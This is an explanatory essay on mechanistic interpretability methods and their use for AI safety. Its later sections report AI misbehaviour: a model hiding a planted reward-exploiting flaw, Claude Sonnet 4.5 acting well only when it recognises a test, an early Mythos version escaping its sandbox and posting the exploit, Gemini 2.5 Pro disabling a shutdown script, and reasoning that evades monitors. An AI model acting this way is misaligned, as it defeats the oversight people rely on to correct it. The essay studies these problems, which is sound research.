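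### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing a layer's activations, it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place.

In their version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If **a**^k is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *m* is

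ŷ^m = W^(1→m) **a**^1 + W^(2→m) **a**^2 + … + W^(m→m) **a**^m

where W^(k→m) holds the weights from the features of layer *k* to the output at layer *m*. Training penalizes both errors in the prediction and the number and strength of active features. The researchers trained such transcoders on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku.

With all its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts that the original got wrong. But the two still disagreed too often to be treated as the same model.

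They made it exact by tying it to one prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded where every head attended, and fixed the attention at those values. They also recorded the transcoder's errors and added them back in as separate, unexplained items. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It also has a simple structure, because the direct effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is now

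A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

This is the attribution formula that the vision researchers used, an activation times a weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the predicted token. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential part. This typically removes 90% of the features, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour than the full one could. Hundreds of features remain, and the researchers group those with similar roles by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough.

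### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest graphs comes from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model computes the sum along parallel paths. On the path for the last digits, a group of features that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 excites features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, combining "about 30" and "about 59" into roughly 92. Together, these paths lead the model to 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

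The step that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of sums. The model needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs because a single feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose one fired for both 1+4 and 2+3. The totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, since the same four inputs are involved. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also fire for a wrong sum.

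The replacement might reach the same output as the original by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graph by changing features in the original model. They set each group of features to the negative of its usual value and observed the effect on the others. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, activity fell in the features for the last digit of the sum but mostly not in those for its size. The model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for "about 30" or "about 59", activity fell along the size path and the last-digit path was largely unaffected.

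This is good evidence that the two paths are separate, because the graph predicted which features would change and which wouldn't. It is weaker evidence for the details. The answer 98 ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9, but in that case reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. Setting features to negative values is also a stronger change than removing them, and may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

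Both the graph and the experiments also hold attention fixed, so neither shows why a head attends where it does. In another example, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt has supplied the N. The graph traces the letters D, A and G to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has hardly any effect in the graph, probably because it mainly influences attention.

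In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that draws such graphs for models whose weights are public.

### Weights for every image, graphs for one prompt

The biggest change from the work on InceptionV1 is the meaning of a line in the circuit diagram. In a vision circuit, a line between two neurons represents a weight fixed by training. The weight is the same for every image, so Cammarata could interpret the curve circuit without choosing one. A researcher needs a specific image only to measure how much each connection contributed to one response.

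Each line in an attribution graph shows how much one feature contributes to a later one on a particular prompt. That contribution depends on how active the earlier feature is on that prompt and on where the attention heads attend. The graph for 36+59 therefore doesn't show how the model adds 47 and 18. It is closer to a list of what contributed to one neuron's response to one photograph than to the circuit behind that response.

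Comparing graphs for many prompts can help identify shared mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) describes a result from Anthropic's companion paper, in which the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits. This suggests a shared mechanism, but only for the cases compared.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret weights that are the same for every prompt. For a direct connection through the residual stream, they multiply the weights with which feature *s* writes by the weights with which feature *t* reads to get V_st. But many of the largest values are meaningless. For a feature that makes the model name a game, several of the strongest connections came from features with no clear relation to games. Such values, called interference weights, are a side effect of superposition and can be large even between features that are never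 active together.

To remove them, the researchers adjusted each weight by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over many texts. The fraction is roughly how active *s* is when *t* is active. Suppose the game feature has a weight of 5 from a feature for Portuguese verbs and a weight of 1 from a feature for dice. If the verb feature is never active when the game feature is active, the verb feature's adjusted weight is 0. If the dice feature has an activation of 2 when the game feature is active, the dice feature's adjusted weight is 2.

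The adjustment made many more of the game feature's strongest connections understandable, but it also promoted some connections whose original weights were tiny, and it doesn't handle inhibition well. Researchers who use it also need statistics from texts to know which weights matter, so they are no longer reading an algorithm from the weights alone. The method worked best on a small domain, two-digit addition. There the researchers could chart each feature's response to every possible pair of numbers, and the weights helped them extend the account of 36+59 to other sums.

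### Training models with few weights

Ordinary models have too many overlapping connections, so another option is to train a model that has few. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a handful of connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

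The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

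One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The diagram shows the complete circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early MLP turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model.

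A better test came from a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With invented numbers, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.08 separates them. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a nested list of that length as a simple one.

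Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The circuits team had called for this kind of test in 2020, but its own articles contain few such tests.

But the researchers chose this circuit because it looked simple. Its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts they left out of the description have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, and they were unsure whether more complicated behaviour has a simple description.

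To study ordinary models, the researchers experimented with "bridges", which translate between an ordinary model's activations and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These two cases suggest that a sparse model can help explain an ordinary one, but the researchers called the results preliminary.

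In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually. The same procedure found no comparable fraction in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into simpler parts without changing the model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method and lists the vision researchers' factorizations and expanded weights among the method's forerunners. Singular value decomposition, the standard factorization it discusses, works on one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition.

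Bushnaq and colleagues, at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, have applied a later version to a whole language model. It writes each table of weights as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The part u_c v_cᵀ reads one direction, v_c, from its input and writes another, u_c, to its output. There can be more parts than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

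Many sums of this kind would give the same table. The method looks for one in which the model needs as few parts as possible on any given text. A second network predicts which parts are necessary at each token. The model must then give nearly the same output when the method removes the others, wholly or partly and in any combination.

That last condition matters because errors can cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts together might discard them. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so under the stricter rule both count as necessary. Nobody can test every combination, so the method tests random ones and searches for those that do the most damage.

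Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many of the parts respond to recognizable kinds of text. Some computations in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have split them up. In one case, a pair of parts in the query and key weights detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited by hand the parts involved in predicting words for emotions, and this changed the model as they expected.

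The parts are fixed, like the weights of a vision circuit, and only the set of necessary parts changes from text to text. This method is therefore closer to the 2020 goal than attribution graphs are, but its selection of parts isn't yet reliable. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved when a search removed the most damaging combination of "unnecessary" parts. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so a long search can still severely disrupt the model's output without removing anything the method marks as necessary. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, though they don't claim to have reached the right level. Some parts also seem to do two unrelated jobs.

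In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each part of the weights to the features in the activations that it reads or writes. This gives the method another way to choose among decompositions that fit equally well. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, a model about 120 times as large as the one that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, and report that it recovered mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit. However, the parts now depend on getting the features right, and sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model can give different features.

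### Averaging over many texts

Anthropic's newest tool, the Jacobian lens, still works with activations but isn't limited to one prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here measure how much a small change in each internal activation would change the model's later output. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it never writes them.

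Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can report these concepts, hold them when told to, and use them in reasoning steps it doesn't write out. They compared this with the "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience about which brain activity people are conscious of. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on the theory, commented on the research in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after discussing it with one of the researchers for weeks. The Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

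For the study of circuits, the averaging matters most. It gives a concept one definition for all texts, which an attribution graph doesn't. It can also hide effects, since an activation that raises a word's probability in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would average to zero. The lens helps find the features a model represents, but it doesn't show which weights compute them, so tracing the circuits between features requires other methods.

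## How far it scales, and what it can do for AI safety

Most of these methods still rely on a person to decide what a neuron, feature or connection means, which takes time. The OpenAI team expected to finish its study of the ten curve detectors in a week, but it took months.

### The cost of human analysis

If every ten neurons took two months to study, InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons would take one team about 167 years. Language models are far larger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Studying those at the same pace would take 500,000 years.

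The circuits team replied that it had spent most of those months on details, and that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance, as they were for the curve detectors. Its Microscope website shows a neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples within seconds. At five minutes per neuron, one person could look at every neuron in InceptionV1 in about five months of full-time work. At the same rate, the 30 million features would take about 1,250 working years, which a large company could afford. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and none of these estimates includes the connections between neurons or features.

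A quick look at a neuron can also mislead, as with 4a:406, which looks like a curve detector but detects cups and pans. The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats and cars, may be a more embarrassing case. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, discussed it in an October 2026 essay that the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata had seen the neuron's grid of pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes.

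According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This supports the new reading, because a neuron for animal faces and cars would have no obvious reason to respond to pool tables. If the neuron is 4e:55, though, the V-shape reading must also explain the cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported in 2020. Either way, experienced researchers disagree about this neuron even after studying it at length.

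In his 2020 slides, Olah suggested two ways to make larger networks manageable. One was to understand circuits hierarchically. If ten neurons form a family and ten families form a larger unit, 10,000 neurons become 100 units. The other was to study the differences, or "diffs", between networks. If a new network shared 90% of its features with one that researchers already understood, they would only have to study the other 10%. This second idea only works if universality holds at least roughly. Neither idea has eliminated the manual work, and researchers still group related features by hand when they draw attribution graphs.

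Olah also challenged the field to understand a single network completely, even if it took immense effort. The challenge was still open in 2025, when a member of OpenAI's interpretability team wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay describes an interpretable GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, as something researchers might eventually achieve.

### Explanations written by language models

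Since 2023, researchers have had language models do much of the looking. One model reads texts in which the activations of a neuron or feature are marked, and writes a short explanation of what it responds to. Another model sees only the explanation and some new text, and guesses the activation at each word. The explanation's score is the correlation between the real activations a_i and the guesses g_i:

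score = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(g_i − ḡ) / √[Σ_i (a_i − ā)² · Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)²]

where ā and ḡ are the averages. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

An invented neuron that responds to both vehicles and cats shows how to read the score. Suppose the explanation is just "vehicles":

| Word | Real activation | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| car | 8 | 8 |
| truck | 6 | 8 |
| cat | 6 | 0 |
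| the | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0 | 0 |

The explanation scores 0.73 even though it leaves out half of what the neuron does. The guesses account for only about 54% of the variation in the activations, which is the square of the score.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a harder test, in which researchers would replace the model's real activations with those guessed from the explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. This would show whether what the explanation misses matters to the rest of the network. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

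In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons automatically. By their measure, they could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points, so luck can't explain the increase. A looser standard might explain part of it, because the 2023 count included only neurons whose explanations predicted their activations well, whereas a neuron can have one main meaning and still fire at other things.

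Anthropic also uses language models to label its features, which Amodei calls "autointerpretability". By 2026, automated systems were also helping to monitor training. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that picked out sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and used them to flag transcripts during the model's training.

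Having a language model write the labels solves the problem of time, but someone still has to judge whether the labels are right. If a second language model does the checking, it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's safety tests, where the models that evaluate Claude come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

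### How much is still unexplained

The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be 3% of the model's concepts if it contains a billion, but that total is a guess. Olah has gone further, suggesting that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

Attribution graphs are also incomplete. The Anthropic researchers who introduced them estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, such as the one for 36+59, come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs don't explain attention or the transcoders' errors.

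Cammarata gives a much more hopeful estimate in his essay. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he found that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. (A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers, and a pole is apparently one of these two directions.) Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

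He also has a new explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things, which he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it branches out from its first meaning to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired at "pr", at strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses, and at some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too. Cammarata helped propose both this explanation and superposition, and now thinks the field was wrong to choose superposition.

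The "pr" example is impressive because the hidden connection could easily have been absent. But a broad enough theme will fit almost any list of examples, so a better test is whether the theme predicts how the neuron responds to new examples, including ones it should ignore. The number of neurons that an audit reports as having "one main job" depends on how strictly the auditor applies this test.

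Zvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly. They come from different models and use different standards. He considers the essay an important result that some people have oversold, and reports that several interpretability researchers reacted more calmly than people outside the field. The claim that larger models have narrower, more recognizable neurons fits poorly with experiments in which people found larger vision models no easier to interpret. But those participants had only seconds to look at each neuron, and the largest network they saw was tiny compared with current language models.

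Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that readable neurons would be enough. In a deliberately silly example, he told the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs, and a researcher who knows only what each neuron does alone has not looked at any of those pairs.

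For safety, what the unexplained neurons do matters more than how many there are. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, which is enough to contain something dangerous. Anything as complex as a habit of deceiving people would probably leave traces in the explained neurons too, but training could hide them. If developers use an interpretability tool to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the tool stops detecting it, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in a way the tool can't detect.

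### The argument for reading a model's aims

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present greater assurance about how AI systems will behave as one of the main benefits the field promises. Behaviour can already be tested directly, so why look inside? The argument, which Amodei makes in a less formal way, goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and may give it aims that nobody intended.
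2. A model with such aims could behave well whenever it recognizes a test, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims.
3. If the aims influence what the model does, they must exist somewhere in its weights and activations.
4. Researchers who can read the weights and activations could therefore find the aims before the model acts on them.

Amodei compares behavioural tests for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from the way they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

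A small calculation shows what a look inside could add. By Bayes' rule, after a model passes a test,

new odds of deception = old odds × P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | honest)

Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, or odds of 1 to 9. If honest and deceptive models both pass a behavioural test 99% of the time, passing the test doesn't change that estimate. But suppose a scan of a model's internals comes back clean for 95% of honest models and only 20% of deceptive ones. A clean scan then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.2/0.95, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.3%.

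I have made these numbers up, and that is the real difficulty: nobody knows the error rates of a real scan.

 To estimate them, researchers need models whose aims they already know.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. An aim that affects behaviour is, almost by definition, somewhere in the network, but it might not take a form that a person would recognize. It could be spread over thousands of features, none of which looks suspicious alone.

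### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can get a model with a known aim by training that aim into it. In an Anthropic experiment, a "red team" trained a flaw into a language model, and "blue teams" tried to find the flaw without knowing what it was. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Three of the four blue teams found the flaw. Amodei stresses that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

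The result shows that sparse autoencoders can help uncover a hidden aim, but not that they were necessary. The successful teams also had the model's training data, and searching it was useful on its own. The team that failed had neither the data nor the model's weights, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of looking inside the model from the benefit of reading its training data.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The blue teams knew there was something to look for. The red team had planted the flaw with short, specific training, which may leave a more concentrated trace than an aim that develops gradually. A high success rate in these games is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well the same tools would work on an ordinary model.

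Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved a problem that nobody had planted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses it as the leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

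Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which changes a model's activations along one direction while it runs. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations on texts that involve being tested, and subtract the average on similar texts that don't. If *v* is the result and *x* is the list of activations at some layer, the researchers replace *x* with

x′ = x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the signal for "this is a test" weakened, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

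This is the best practical support for the second step of the safety argument, because the behavioural test had failed and looking inside the model exposed the failure. The 8% figure is less certain. Steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. Steering also puts the model in an unusual state, which could cause some misbehaviour. The method also used only a direction and did not require a circuit.

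### Interpretability in system cards

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's cards now include evidence from inside the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried attribution graphs, sparse-autoencoder features and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Anthropic also used these tools on Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (April 2026). Early versions of the model took reckless steps to complete their tasks. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted details of its exploit on public websites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found active features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. TechRadar's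 *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reports that these signals did not always show up in the model's responses.

Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion about Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The model sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and the company's analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. A model that knowingly takes a forbidden action needs different training, rather than the clearer instructions a model needs when it doesn't recognize that the action is forbidden.

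The reliability of such findings depends on whether the features are labeled correctly. A feature called "concealment" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because it is working on a security problem about hiding things. To tell which, researchers can suppress the feature and check whether the model stops concealing its actions. Without such an experiment, the label is a hypothesis, as "curve detector" was before the team tested it with curves they drew themselves.

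The need for evidence of this kind is growing. Many safety teams rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that this misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

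### Whether to aim for full understanding

In his essay, Amodei set the most ambitious timetable. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, including any tendency to lie or seek power. He bet that the field would have one within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged other companies to invest more in interpretability and supported limits on chip exports to China, which he hoped would allow more time for the research.

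Google DeepMind's team had reached a different view by the end of 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. Their results on practical tasks were disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also went badly. On the Sonnet 4.5 problem, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

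Despite these failures at particular jobs, the team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a planted goal. But if researchers already know what they want to detect, the team now recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

Google DeepMind calls its new programme "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internal computations. This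 approach works only while models write down the reasoning that matters.

Nanda made the same case for measurable tasks in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He was blunter about the original goal in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*: "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." He sees no realistic route to the firm guarantees that some people want. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

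One long-standing sceptic who replied to the DeepMind post thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and blamed the field's excessive deference to its leading figures. Another commenter worried that the team was now too practical. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that a rule requiring research to prove useful within ten years would have served them poorly. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

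*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim of understanding models fully. Its author compares pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

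As evidence of progress, he points to the sparse models he and his colleagues trained at OpenAI. The 2022 indirect-object circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the progress, because the newer models were trained to be simple, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. He acknowledges the difference but thinks the techniques can be extended to existing models.

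A commenter on his essay questioned whether "full understanding" means anything achievable. A large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with complete reliability, such as whether the model intends to deceive its users, would require ruling out hidden structures elsewhere that change the answer. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit show that such structures exist. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than before, the commenter saw little difference between it and the pragmatic programme.

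Another reply gave a better reason to continue the ambitious work. Pragmatic tools detect a signal that developers will be tempted to train against, and the more they do so, the less reliable the signal becomes. A researcher who understands the mechanism behind the behaviour might be able to correct its cause instead, which would reduce the incentive to evade the tool. No one has yet demonstrated this on a large model.

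Anthropic's team has since moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey wrote that its main goal had been to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activations and investigating why they misbehaved in recent cybersecurity incidents. It still does basic research, but at several levels of detail. Cammarata's essay has renewed interest in studying models neuron by neuron. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
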